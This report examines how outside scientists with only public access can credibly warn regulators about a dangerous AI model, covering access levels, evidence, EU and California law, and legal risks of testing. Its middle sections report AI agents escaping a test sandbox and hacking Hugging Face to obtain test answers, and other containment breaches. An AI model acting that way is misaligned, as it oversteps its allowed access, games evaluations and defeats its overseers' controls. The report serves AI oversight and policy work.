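# How outside scientists can credibly warn regulators about a dangerous AI model without privileged access

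## What an outside alert is, and what outsiders can see

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer biology questions, translate contracts and do many other tasks without separate training for each. Some of these abilities could help a person cause severe harm. Suppose a university research group suspects that a particular model has such abilities, perhaps because its answers about attacking computer networks look better than they should. The group has a paid account that any customer can buy, but it has no contract with the company, no confidential documents and no power to demand them. To persuade a regulator to investigate the model, the group has to argue from what the public can see.

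An outside alert is a warning that a particular AI model poses a severe danger, based on evidence gathered without privileged access. Outside scientists are researchers who have no contract, special account or confidential information from the model's developer, the company that trains and offers it. They send the alert to a regulator or another body with the power to act, which in the European Union may be a scientific panel that can issue a formal alert of its own. The alert succeeds if someone with better access decides to check whether the danger is real, so it does not have to settle that question itself.

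### Who else can give a warning

Outside scientists usually know less about an AI model than the other people who warn about it. An employee who reports wrongdoing has seen the internal tests or heard colleagues argue over them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with such arguments, who said that many employees no longer think it safe to release the companies' strongest internal models. Outside scientists could not have learned this by querying a public model.

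Contracted evaluators test models under an agreement with the developer, often before release. METR, for example, measures how well models carry out substantial tasks, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. The agreement gives evaluators access but makes them less independent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists remedies that include pooled funding for audits and a legal right to publish critical findings.

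Government institutes have state backing, but they also mostly test models by agreement with developers. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) report in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has voluntary testing agreements with developers.

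The university group has signed no evaluation contract, so none can keep it from publishing, but developers still have some power over it. They decide who gets access and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out, and researchers who probe models risk losing that access or facing legal threats. The distinction between evaluators and outsiders is also less clear than the job titles suggest. Brundage and colleagues report that most third-party evaluators get only the same public access as ordinary users.

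### What a paid account reaches

Customers always use a model as part of a larger system. Hurel and colleagues distinguish the model, which is the trained neural network, from the system, which also includes the interface, safety filters and data connections that a developer adds. Customers reach the system through a chat window or an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send inputs and collect outputs, thousands at a time if the developer's rate limits allow. For a major model, the developer usually publishes a system card, a document describing its tests, risks and safeguards. Deployed safeguards limit customers' access to the model's most dangerous abilities. They include training the model to refuse some requests and running classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen for misuse.

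Safeguards can hide much of what a model can do from outside testers. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered those requests instead. Anthropic gave only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers access to Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic estimated that the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but a group testing for biological or cyber danger would trigger them almost every time.

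*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* collects results from professional testers. Vals AI, a testing firm, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the firm's biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused and at 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure. Neither figure measures Fable 5 by itself. Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch between models in a separate log and not in the answer, so a tester who did not search the logs could credit one model with another's work. Anthropic also required every user to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which has a private set of reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on those terms.

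### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Researchers classify access to a model by how much of its inner workings a tester can see. The usual terms come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines them for AI. With black-box access, a tester can send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, or some of its activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer). White-box access covers everything inside the model, including the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and allows fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the tester picks. The paper also defines "outside-the-box" access, which is access to information about how the developer built, tested and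 deployed the model.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares black-box access to crash-testing a car, and weight access to crash-testing it and inspecting every component. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) are harsher about black-box testing in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, comparing it to doing biology without a microscope and saying that it mostly amounts to asking a machine whether it is safe.

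Casper and colleagues give more specific reasons to doubt black-box testing. There are so many possible inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter, and they can miss rare failures or deliberately planted triggers. Testers also cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it, which was the problem with Fable 5. The case for black-box testing is that it examines the system people actually use. A developer's source code or training recipe does not show how the finished model will behave, since two models with the same structure can behave very differently. For these reasons, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit and holds that its results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice. That seems right for a given input on a given day, but it is too strong as a statement about the model, because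 the tester may not know which component produced the answer.

Some developers release a model's weights for anyone to download. Outside scientists can then get white-box access without asking permission, but they still can't see the developer's internal records. Closed models are harder to study because outsiders can reach them only through an API or a chat product.

### Three levels of access, and the customer below them

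Even among contracted evaluators, "access" can mean very different things. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access without defining the word. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three levels to make the term concrete, each covering access to the model, information about it and time to test. The top row of the table shows the access an ordinary customer has.

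| | Access to the model | Information | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | Commercial version only, with safeguards on and rate limits | Whatever the developer publishes | None |
| Access Level 1 | Black-box queries; versions from earlier in training; versions without training to refuse harmful requests; the model's written reasoning; a switch for the safety classifiers | Sensitive topics in the training data; the developer's standing instructions to the model; safety measures and how well the filters perform; statements about internal test results | At least 20 business days |
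| Access Level 2 | Level 1, plus fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks words, word probabilities and classifier responses | Level 1, plus the settings for tools and data, and a detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| Access Level 3 | Level 2, plus full view of the model's internal computations, custom training methods and direct inspection of the classifiers | Level 2, plus a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

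Charnock and colleagues treat Level 1 as the minimum under the Code and Level 2 as the current state of the art. As far as they could tell, no external evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They worked from public information, so private arrangements may go further. The public record suggests that practice often falls short. For example, Apollo Research and the UK institute had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week.

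Level 1 access includes much more than a paid account does, although both are "black-box". Hurel and colleagues come close to equating the two when they summarise Level 1 as queries plus basic documentation, which leaves out the items that would help most. Suppose the university group asks a hard question about virology and gets a useless answer. The model may lack the knowledge, its training may have taught it to hold back, or a filter may have passed the question to a weaker model. The group can't tell which from the answer alone. An evaluator at Level 1 could put the same question to a version without refusal training, read the reasoning and turn the classifiers off. Charnock and colleagues conclude that people in the group's position cannot reliably evaluate a model, since safeguards can obscure what it is able to do and rate limits may keep the number of trials too low for statistically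 significant results.

These limits have partial exceptions. Developers sometimes sell grey-box features to customers; Charnock and colleagues mention fine-tuning of OpenAI's GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure service. Once a model is public, the 20-day limit no longer applies, so a group can test it for months. But companies frequently update their systems, as Brundage and colleagues note, and a developer can retune its classifiers at any time, so a result from March may not hold in May.

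### Queries, documents and observed use

Querying the model is one of three sources of evidence available to outside scientists. For example, *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) reports a test in which a public consumer chatbot could give detailed technical guidance for building biometric identification and social scoring systems. The paper also urges developers to show model versions and settings in their public interfaces. Without that information, other people cannot easily repeat such a test.

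Outsiders can also read system cards, safety policies, announcements and leaked documents. These can disclose things that a tester would have trouble finding by experiment. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* pointed out that Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 listed three classes of safeguard, while the system card described a further category.

The remaining source is observed use, meaning what people do with a model and what happens as a result. It includes conversations that users publish, incident reports, and software or research made with the model's help.

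Outsiders can judge the strongest models only indirectly, through documents and observed use. Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to Mills's sources, and no outside scientist can query them. Some information about what these models can do does become public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Models can also cause harm before they are released. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. An alert about a public model may therefore understate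 what its developer's unreleased models can do.

### False alarms and misses

An outside scientist can raise a false alarm, which is an alert about a danger the model does not pose, or commit a miss, which is a failure to raise an alert about a real danger. Charnock and colleagues argue that poor access makes both errors more likely. Safeguards can hide an ability the model has, and a tester who has little context and cannot rerun enough tests may give too much weight to one alarming answer. A miss can also happen when a group finds good evidence of danger but keeps quiet out of caution.

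*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, and an alert can be treated the same way. The false-alarm rate is the probability of an alert when the danger is absent, and the miss rate is the probability of no alert when the danger is present. A common procedure is to set the highest tolerable false-alarm rate, often 5%, and then look for the test with the lowest miss rate. With the same evidence, a stricter limit on false alarms generally means more misses. To lower both rates, the group needs more or better evidence.

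The 5% false-alarm rate also applies to each test separately. If the group runs twenty independent tests on a harmless model, each for a different danger, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A group that reports only the one positive result and omits the other nineteen misleads the regulator, even if every number in the alert is correct.

The framework also clarifies who has the burden of proof. If a system is presumed to comply with the rules, the tester has to show otherwise, and the company has no reason to volunteer evidence. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* finds this problem in New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which requires bias audits but does not specify whether auditors should presume compliance. If they do, employers do best by releasing as little data as they can. Reversing the presumption would give companies a reason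 to open their records. An outside scientist will usually have to argue against a presumption that the model is acceptable, while the developer holds most of the evidence that could overturn it.

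## Choosing a claim that public evidence can support

How much the university group has to prove depends on what it claims. Suppose it has collected forty worrying answers about virology from a public model. It could argue that the model can help someone make a biological weapon, that the model's filters let through questions they should stop, or that the developer's system card describes those filters wrongly. The forty answers give little support to the weapons claim, which also depends on whether the answers are correct and whether a person could get the same help elsewhere. They might be enough to support the claim about the system card, because the developer has already published its description of the filters and the group can compare the answers with it.

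### Six claims and the evidence for them

| Claim | What would prove it | What outsiders can obtain | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has a dangerous capability | People do a harmful task, or a close stand-in, much better with the model than with other tools | Tests of the public version on harmless stand-ins; results in the system card | An equally skilled group does as well without the model |
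| Its safeguards fail | The system repeatedly gives useful answers to requests the developer said it would block | Dated transcripts and a failure rate | Experts find the answers useless, or nobody can reproduce them on the same version |
| It behaves harmfully unprompted | Complete logs show harmful actions that no instruction called for, at a measured rate | Runs in simulated settings; published accounts of incidents | The full instructions turn out to have asked for the behaviour |
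| It is already causing harm | Evidence of the damage, of the model's use, and that the damage would have been smaller without it | Incident reports, court records, conversations that users publish | The people responsible used another tool, or would have succeeded anyway |
| The developer has broken a legal duty or a published commitment | The exact wording of the duty, and conduct that contradicts it | Laws, safety frameworks, system cards, release dates | A confidential filing or an exception in the text covers the conduct |
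| The model meets the legal test for stricter rules, but regulators have not classified it | Training records above the legal threshold, or an official evaluation of its abilities | Estimates of training computation; benchmark scores | Records below the threshold, together with ordinary benchmark scores |

It is easier to prove that a model can do a task than to prove that it can't, because one verified success is enough, while a hundred failures may only reflect bad prompts or a filter that blocked the answers. Proving that a capability is dangerous is harder. It has to give uplift, meaning that people do better at a harmful task with the model than with the other tools they have. Without that comparison, the group has shown that the model knows some biology, but not that it is dangerous.

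Black-box access is better suited to claims about safeguards, but developers rarely promise a perfect filter, so one bad answer does little to contradict what they have said. The group needs a failure rate and a published standard to compare it with. It should also keep this claim separate from the one about capability, because a filter that lets through a useless answer has failed without adding much danger, and a very capable model may be safe to sell if its filters work.

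Claims about unprompted behaviour depend on what people told the model to do, and outsiders rarely see the full instructions. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems, and five days later OpenAI said the agents responsible were its own. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with the safety classifiers off and the models confined to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents exploited an unknown software flaw to get out, then hacked Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test. Nobody seems to have told them to do this. But Arnold and Llerena list facts that would make the episode more or less alarming and that outsiders could not work out from OpenAI's summary, such as how hard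 the sandbox was to escape, what incentives the task gave the models, and how their safeguards differed from those on public models.

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) announced a brief on the breach, and the brief's wording is a good model for this kind of claim. The panel of 40 experts, which the UN General Assembly established, separated what the incident showed from what more capable agents might do later. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat that uncertainty as evidence that the systems would stay controllable.

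To show that a model is already causing harm, the group has to establish that someone used the model and that its help made a difference. The second is usually harder to establish. A criminal's published chat log may prove that they consulted a chatbot, but they might have committed the same crime using a search engine instead.

If scientists allege that a developer broke a duty, public documents can provide most of the evidence. California's frontier AI law, SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a promise in the framework can become a legal obligation. They must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the time they release a new frontier model, and anyone can check whether they have done so.

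Allegations about confidential filings are much riskier. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*), but the public does not normally see those reports. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026), OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, so an alert accusing it of not telling the regulator would have been false. Outsiders could make the same mistake in California, which exempts incident reports from its public-records law.

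### What EU law requires of an alert

In the EU, only the scientific panel can issue a qualified alert, and a majority of its members must agree to it. Outside scientists therefore have to give panel members a claim they can adopt. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel may alert the AI Office when it "has reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model either "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions in Article 51 for models "with systemic risk", which face stricter rules. The alert must describe the relevant facts, give reasons and include a contact point for the developer.

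Article 3 of the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but does not define "concrete" or "identifiable". The natural reading is that an alert must name a particular harm and explain how the model could lead to it. "At Union level" presumably concerns scale. The closest defined term is systemic risk, which covers foreseeable damage to public health, safety, security or fundamental rights that can spread widely through the products built on a model. Under Recital 110, systemic risks include major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors, and they increase with a model's capabilities and reach. A fault in one company's chatbot would probably not qualify, but the same fault in a model that thousands of European companies build on might.

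The rest of the Act makes it fairly clear that "reason to suspect" is a lower standard than proof. Under Recital 163, alerts are meant to "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", which would be pointless if the panel had to finish the investigation first. Article 93 sets a higher standard later, requiring an official evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" before the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454 also allows for mistakes by letting the panel correct or withdraw an alert and letting the AI Office ask for more information before it decides. A hunch is still not enough, because the same regulation requires alerts to be "duly reasoned".

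A test result can be a good reason to inspect a model even when it is far from proving that the model is dangerous. Suppose that 10 of every 100 comparable models have a certain dangerous ability, and that a test flags 80% of the models that have it and 10% of those that don't. The test will flag 8 dangerous models and 9 harmless ones, so a flagged model has a 47% chance of having the ability.

A policy argument also supports a low threshold at this stage. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in ineffective policies if they act early or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. An alert that leads only to questions avoids much of this problem. Regulators can also use the questions to get information that outsiders could never have supplied. In *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the European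 Commission reports that panel members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. The AI Office asked the companies about every instance in which a model had breached containment.

### The Article 51 route

An alert about classification does not need to describe a particular harm. Under Article 51, a model belongs in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises as the best models improve, so an unchanged model can later fall below it. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, using criteria in Annex XIII that include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data and the amount of computation.

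The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). If the group can show that a model probably passed this threshold, which it may be able to estimate from published facts, it does not also have to prove what the model can do. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the developer can then contest the classification by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk. Below the threshold there is no presumption, so the group needs evidence about the model's abilities or impact.

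Both routes work best for a model that is already on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Herbosch and Bastians conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but future incidents may not be.

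### What California's definitions cover

SB 53 uses much more specific definitions. It applies to frontier models, which took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU figure. A "catastrophic risk" is a "foreseeable and material risk" that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

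- given "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risks from information that anyone can find in much the same form without using a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model. The exclusion may apply if the same answer is in a textbook, but not if it is available only from a rival company's chatbot. In the tests, the comparison group should therefore use books and ordinary search, not another AI model.

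Under California's SB 53, members of the public can report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the term covers only four kinds of event. Three require actual harm: theft of or tampering with model weights that causes death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred. The fourth is a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". When Arnold and Llerena applied these definitions to the Hugging Face breach, they could not say with confidence that it qualified. The models may not have deceived anyone, and the limited damage fell far short of mass injury. New York and Illinois use the same definition. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but later asked California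 to strengthen it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

Evidence that a model could help with a future attack therefore does not fit California's public reporting channel, however strong it is. The group would do better to compare its results with what the developer has published, because SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the developer has a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith, and whether that defence applies may depend on internal records.

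### Rewriting "this model is a bioweapons risk"

No experiment could refute the claim "this model is a bioweapons risk," because it does not identify the version or the task, and nearly any source of biological knowledge carries some risk. The group can fix this by specifying four details.

It starts with the model, and records the exact version, the dates, the settings and whether the system passed any questions to a different model. Next it picks a task that is safe to test and publish, such as finding the faults in written accounts of laboratory work with harmless viruses. It then needs a comparison group of similar people, assigned at random, who do the same task without AI. Last, it names the harm it fears and explains how the task relates to it. With invented numbers, the result might read:

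> Between 2 and 13 March, 60 biology students used Model M, version 3.1, through its public API with default safeguards. Of these, 33 passed a test of troubleshooting laboratory work with harmless viruses, compared with 18 of 60 similar students who had only textbooks and a search engine without AI answers. Growing a dangerous virus requires some of the same skills, so we have reason to suspect that this model could help someone with basic training to cause an outbreak across several EU countries.

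The pass rate rose from 30% to 55%. With groups this size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 8 to 42 percentage points, so the students probably benefited, but how much is very uncertain. The claim would fail if a second study found no difference, or if virologists judged that the test had little to do with the skills an attacker lacks. Extending the result from harmless viruses to an outbreak is still an inference, and the claim is worded to show where that inference begins.

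This statement fits Article 90 better than SB 53. It names a harm, a route to it and a reason for suspicion, although the panel might want stronger evidence for the last step. California's definition requires "expert-level assistance", and a student who beats other students may still be far from an expert. To show that the model meets it, the group would have to give working virologists the same test and find that students using the model scored nearly as well.

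A group that cannot recruit 120 students can make a smaller claim. If the system card states that the classifiers block questions of this kind, and version 3.1 answered 40 of 50 such questions, the group can report that discrepancy without using a comparison group or showing that anyone could build a weapon.

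## Legal risks of testing, and protections for researchers

Before the university group can report that version 3.1 answered 40 of 50 questions its classifiers should have blocked, the group has to send those questions, which may break its contract with the developer. Anyone who opens an account accepts the developer's terms of service, which usually include a usage policy that lists forbidden requests. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of seven developers and found that leading companies' terms prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws, including attempts to get past safeguards. Developers write these rules to deter misuse, but the rules also apply to people who want to report a danger.

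### Suspended accounts

Account suspension is the most likely penalty because a developer can impose it without going to court. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so it is hard to tell how common suspensions are. They also found that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax.

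The case the paper describes most fully is that of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author who helped show that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce existing work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Such suspensions can cost hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account. Midjourney also changed its terms to warn that it would pursue users who cost it money by knowingly infringing copyright.

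A suspension can also stop a scientist's other projects that depend on the same model. Longpre and colleagues describe an incentive to study milder problems, which are less likely to provoke a ban. If many researchers follow this incentive, the most dangerous abilities will get the least outside testing.

### When a test could count as hacking

Developers could also sue under laws against hacking. The main US law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), allows prosecutions and civil lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. The Supreme Court narrowed it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. A paying customer who sends a forbidden question therefore probably does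 not break this law. The Court left open whether a written rule can put part of a system off limits without a technical barrier.

The risk is much greater once a developer has told a researcher to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, found that Power Ventures had broken the Act by continuing to access Facebook after a cease-and-desist letter. A group that opens an account under another name after being banned is in a similar position.

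Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Congress had copy protection on films and software in mind, and it is unclear whether an AI model's safety filter counts as such a measure. If it does, the law allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, so the group's 50 questions could bring a maximum of $125,000 if each were treated as a separate act. But it is hard to call a plain question "circumvention" when the filter did not block it. A prompt designed to defeat the filter more plausibly qualifies, which is one reason to prefer plain questions.

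In 2024 OpenAI accused the *New York Times* of hacking ChatGPT when the newspaper tested it to collect evidence for its copyright lawsuit against the company, as Longpre and colleagues note. OpenAI made the accusation in its defence and did not seek damages for the alleged hacking. In 2025 the judge allowed the newspaper's main copyright claims to proceed.

Some outputs are illegal whatever the tester's purpose. Sexual images of children are the clearest example. Britain also criminalizes collecting information likely to be useful to a terrorist, though academic research can be a reasonable excuse. A developer's permission does not protect anyone from these laws.

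### Lawsuits and subpoenas against critics

Two well-documented cases involve critics who had not tested an AI model. In one, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, automatically collected posts from the social network X and published reports criticising X for leaving disinformation online. X sued in 2023, arguing that CCDH had obtained the data illegally and broken X's terms of service, and that the reports had driven away advertisers.

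A federal judge in California dismissed the case on 25 March 2024. According to *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*, by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which had filed a brief opposing X, the judge wrote that X could not use a contract term to avoid the high standard of proof in defamation law, and that the lawsuit was about punishing CCDH for its speech. X appealed. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reported that Ninth Circuit judges appeared sceptical of X's claims at the hearing. They did not rule that day.

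The dismissal may not help every outside scientist, because X wanted compensation for what advertisers did after reading the reports. A developer could avoid that problem by suing only over forbidden use of its system. A company can also sue in another country. In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit lifted an order that had blocked X's lawsuit in Ireland against Media Matters, another watchdog, over an allegedly defamatory article. Varona (2025), in *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*, reports that the judges thought Media Matters had waited too long to bring the dispute to California.

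In 2025, Elon Musk was suing OpenAI to stop it from restructuring as a for-profit company. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) found that OpenAI used the case to subpoena at least seven nonprofits, many of them critics of the restructuring. A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, and a party to a lawsuit can send one to people outside the case. OpenAI did not accuse the nonprofits of breaking any rule in its subpoenas. In many of the subpoenas, it asked for the names of all the group's funders and for all its documents about the restructuring. OpenAI also asked Encode, a three-person policy group that had worked on SB 53, for its communications about that law.

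OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the subpoenas as a standard way to gather information. He said Encode had supported Musk in the lawsuit without fully disclosing its funding, so OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were behind it (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). The other groups, he said, also seemed to oppose the restructuring and could in theory have had Musk's backing.

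Encode replied that Musk did not fund it and that it would not hand over anything. By October 2025 it had heard nothing more. Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, another of the groups, also avoided producing everything OpenAI wanted. The court had doubts about the scope of OpenAI's requests, and in late August a magistrate judge blocked further demands for information about Musk's offer to buy OpenAI and any role Meta had played in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*).

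The subpoenas still burdened their recipients. Encode's lawyers worked for free, which its general counsel said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. When Johnston later tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer refused, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Johnston's files also included confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees. A university has its own lawyers and more money than the Midas Project, but its researchers may also have promised sources confidentiality, and a demand for funders' names could deter future donors.

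### What each protection covers

Researchers and governments have proposed several kinds of safe harbour, which are promises or laws that protect people who test in good faith. The table includes two that never took effect.

| Protection | Whom it binds | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department policy, 2022 | Federal prosecutors | CFAA charges for good-faith security research | Civil lawsuits, state charges, account bans |
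| DMCA exemption for AI research, refused in 2024 | Would have limited claims under section 1201 | Getting round access controls for research | Contract and CFAA claims, account bans |
| Longpre and colleagues' proposal, 2024 | Developers, if they volunteer | Lawsuits by the developer; account bans | Criminal charges |
| HackerOne's AI framework, 2026 | Companies that adopt it | Lawsuits by the company over good-faith AI research | Systems the company does not own or control |
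| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Developers that signed the relevant chapter | Retaliation against external evaluators they have accepted | Ordinary customers |
| Belgian and Portuguese exemptions | Courts and prosecutors in each country | Finding and reporting security vulnerabilities | Account bans; probably most research on a model's abilities |

The Justice Department's policy defines good-faith security research as testing, investigating or correcting a "security flaw or vulnerability" in a way designed to avoid harm. A way past a model's filters may count as a security flaw. The term is harder to apply to a model that can provide dangerous virology information, since nothing has malfunctioned. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting software flaws, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’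 AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The department can also change the policy without asking Congress.

The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner supported the request for a copyright exemption, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024). The Librarian of Congress refused the exemption in October 2024 on the Copyright Office's advice. The Office concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from developers' control over their own platforms, and that an exemption from section 1201 would not solve them. Klyman and colleagues had conceded that an exemption would not be enough, because researchers could still face claims under the CFAA.

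Longpre and colleagues had proposed a more direct solution in March 2024, asking developers to make a legal and a technical commitment. Under the legal commitment, a developer would promise not to sue researchers who followed its disclosure rules, and would treat their work as authorised under the CFAA. The developer could not be the sole judge of whether they had acted in good faith. Under the technical commitment, it would try not to penalise their accounts, arrange independent review of research proposals, and restore access after a mistaken suspension. Researchers need the technical commitment as well because a promise not to sue is little use to them if they can no longer query the model.

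More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to "academic model safety research", although the authors thought its scope was still ambiguous. Klyman and colleagues reported in June 2024 that several other companies had said they would not change their policies until governments made them. In February 2025, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

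In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced a standard promise that companies could adopt for AI research. Adopters agree not to take legal action over good-faith testing, to waive some restrictive terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else makes a claim against them. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* explains that the promise covers attempts to bypass safety measures and tests for unintended outputs. It also rejects letting a company decide alone what counts as good faith, or withdraw protection afterwards. But adopting the promise does not change which systems a company's programme covers, so researchers still have to check that it includes the model they want to test.

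HackerOne's announcement does not name any developer that had adopted the framework. It lists Anthropic as a customer, but that does not mean Anthropic adopted the framework. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI responded when CyberScoop asked for comment. Adopters display a badge on their HackerOne pages, so the university group can check there whether a developer has adopted it.

Developers that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (safety and security chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, when these evaluators test a model or publish their findings. Evaluators must follow rules of conduct, such as not misusing confidential user data, and a developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30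 business days. The university group could apply for this access, but the promise does not cover it as an ordinary customer. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to do so.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime and has no defence for research in the public interest. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a defence for people who find and report vulnerabilities. Belgium has protected such people since 2023 if they follow set reporting rules, and Portugal adopted a similar exemption in late 2025. These reforms were designed for flaws in computer security, so they share the main limitation of the American policy.

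### Whistleblowers and people who receive leaks

Whistleblower laws usually depend on a working relationship, because they are meant to stop employers from firing or demoting people who report wrongdoing. SB 53 protects employees whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That leaves out many of the developer's staff and everyone outside the company.

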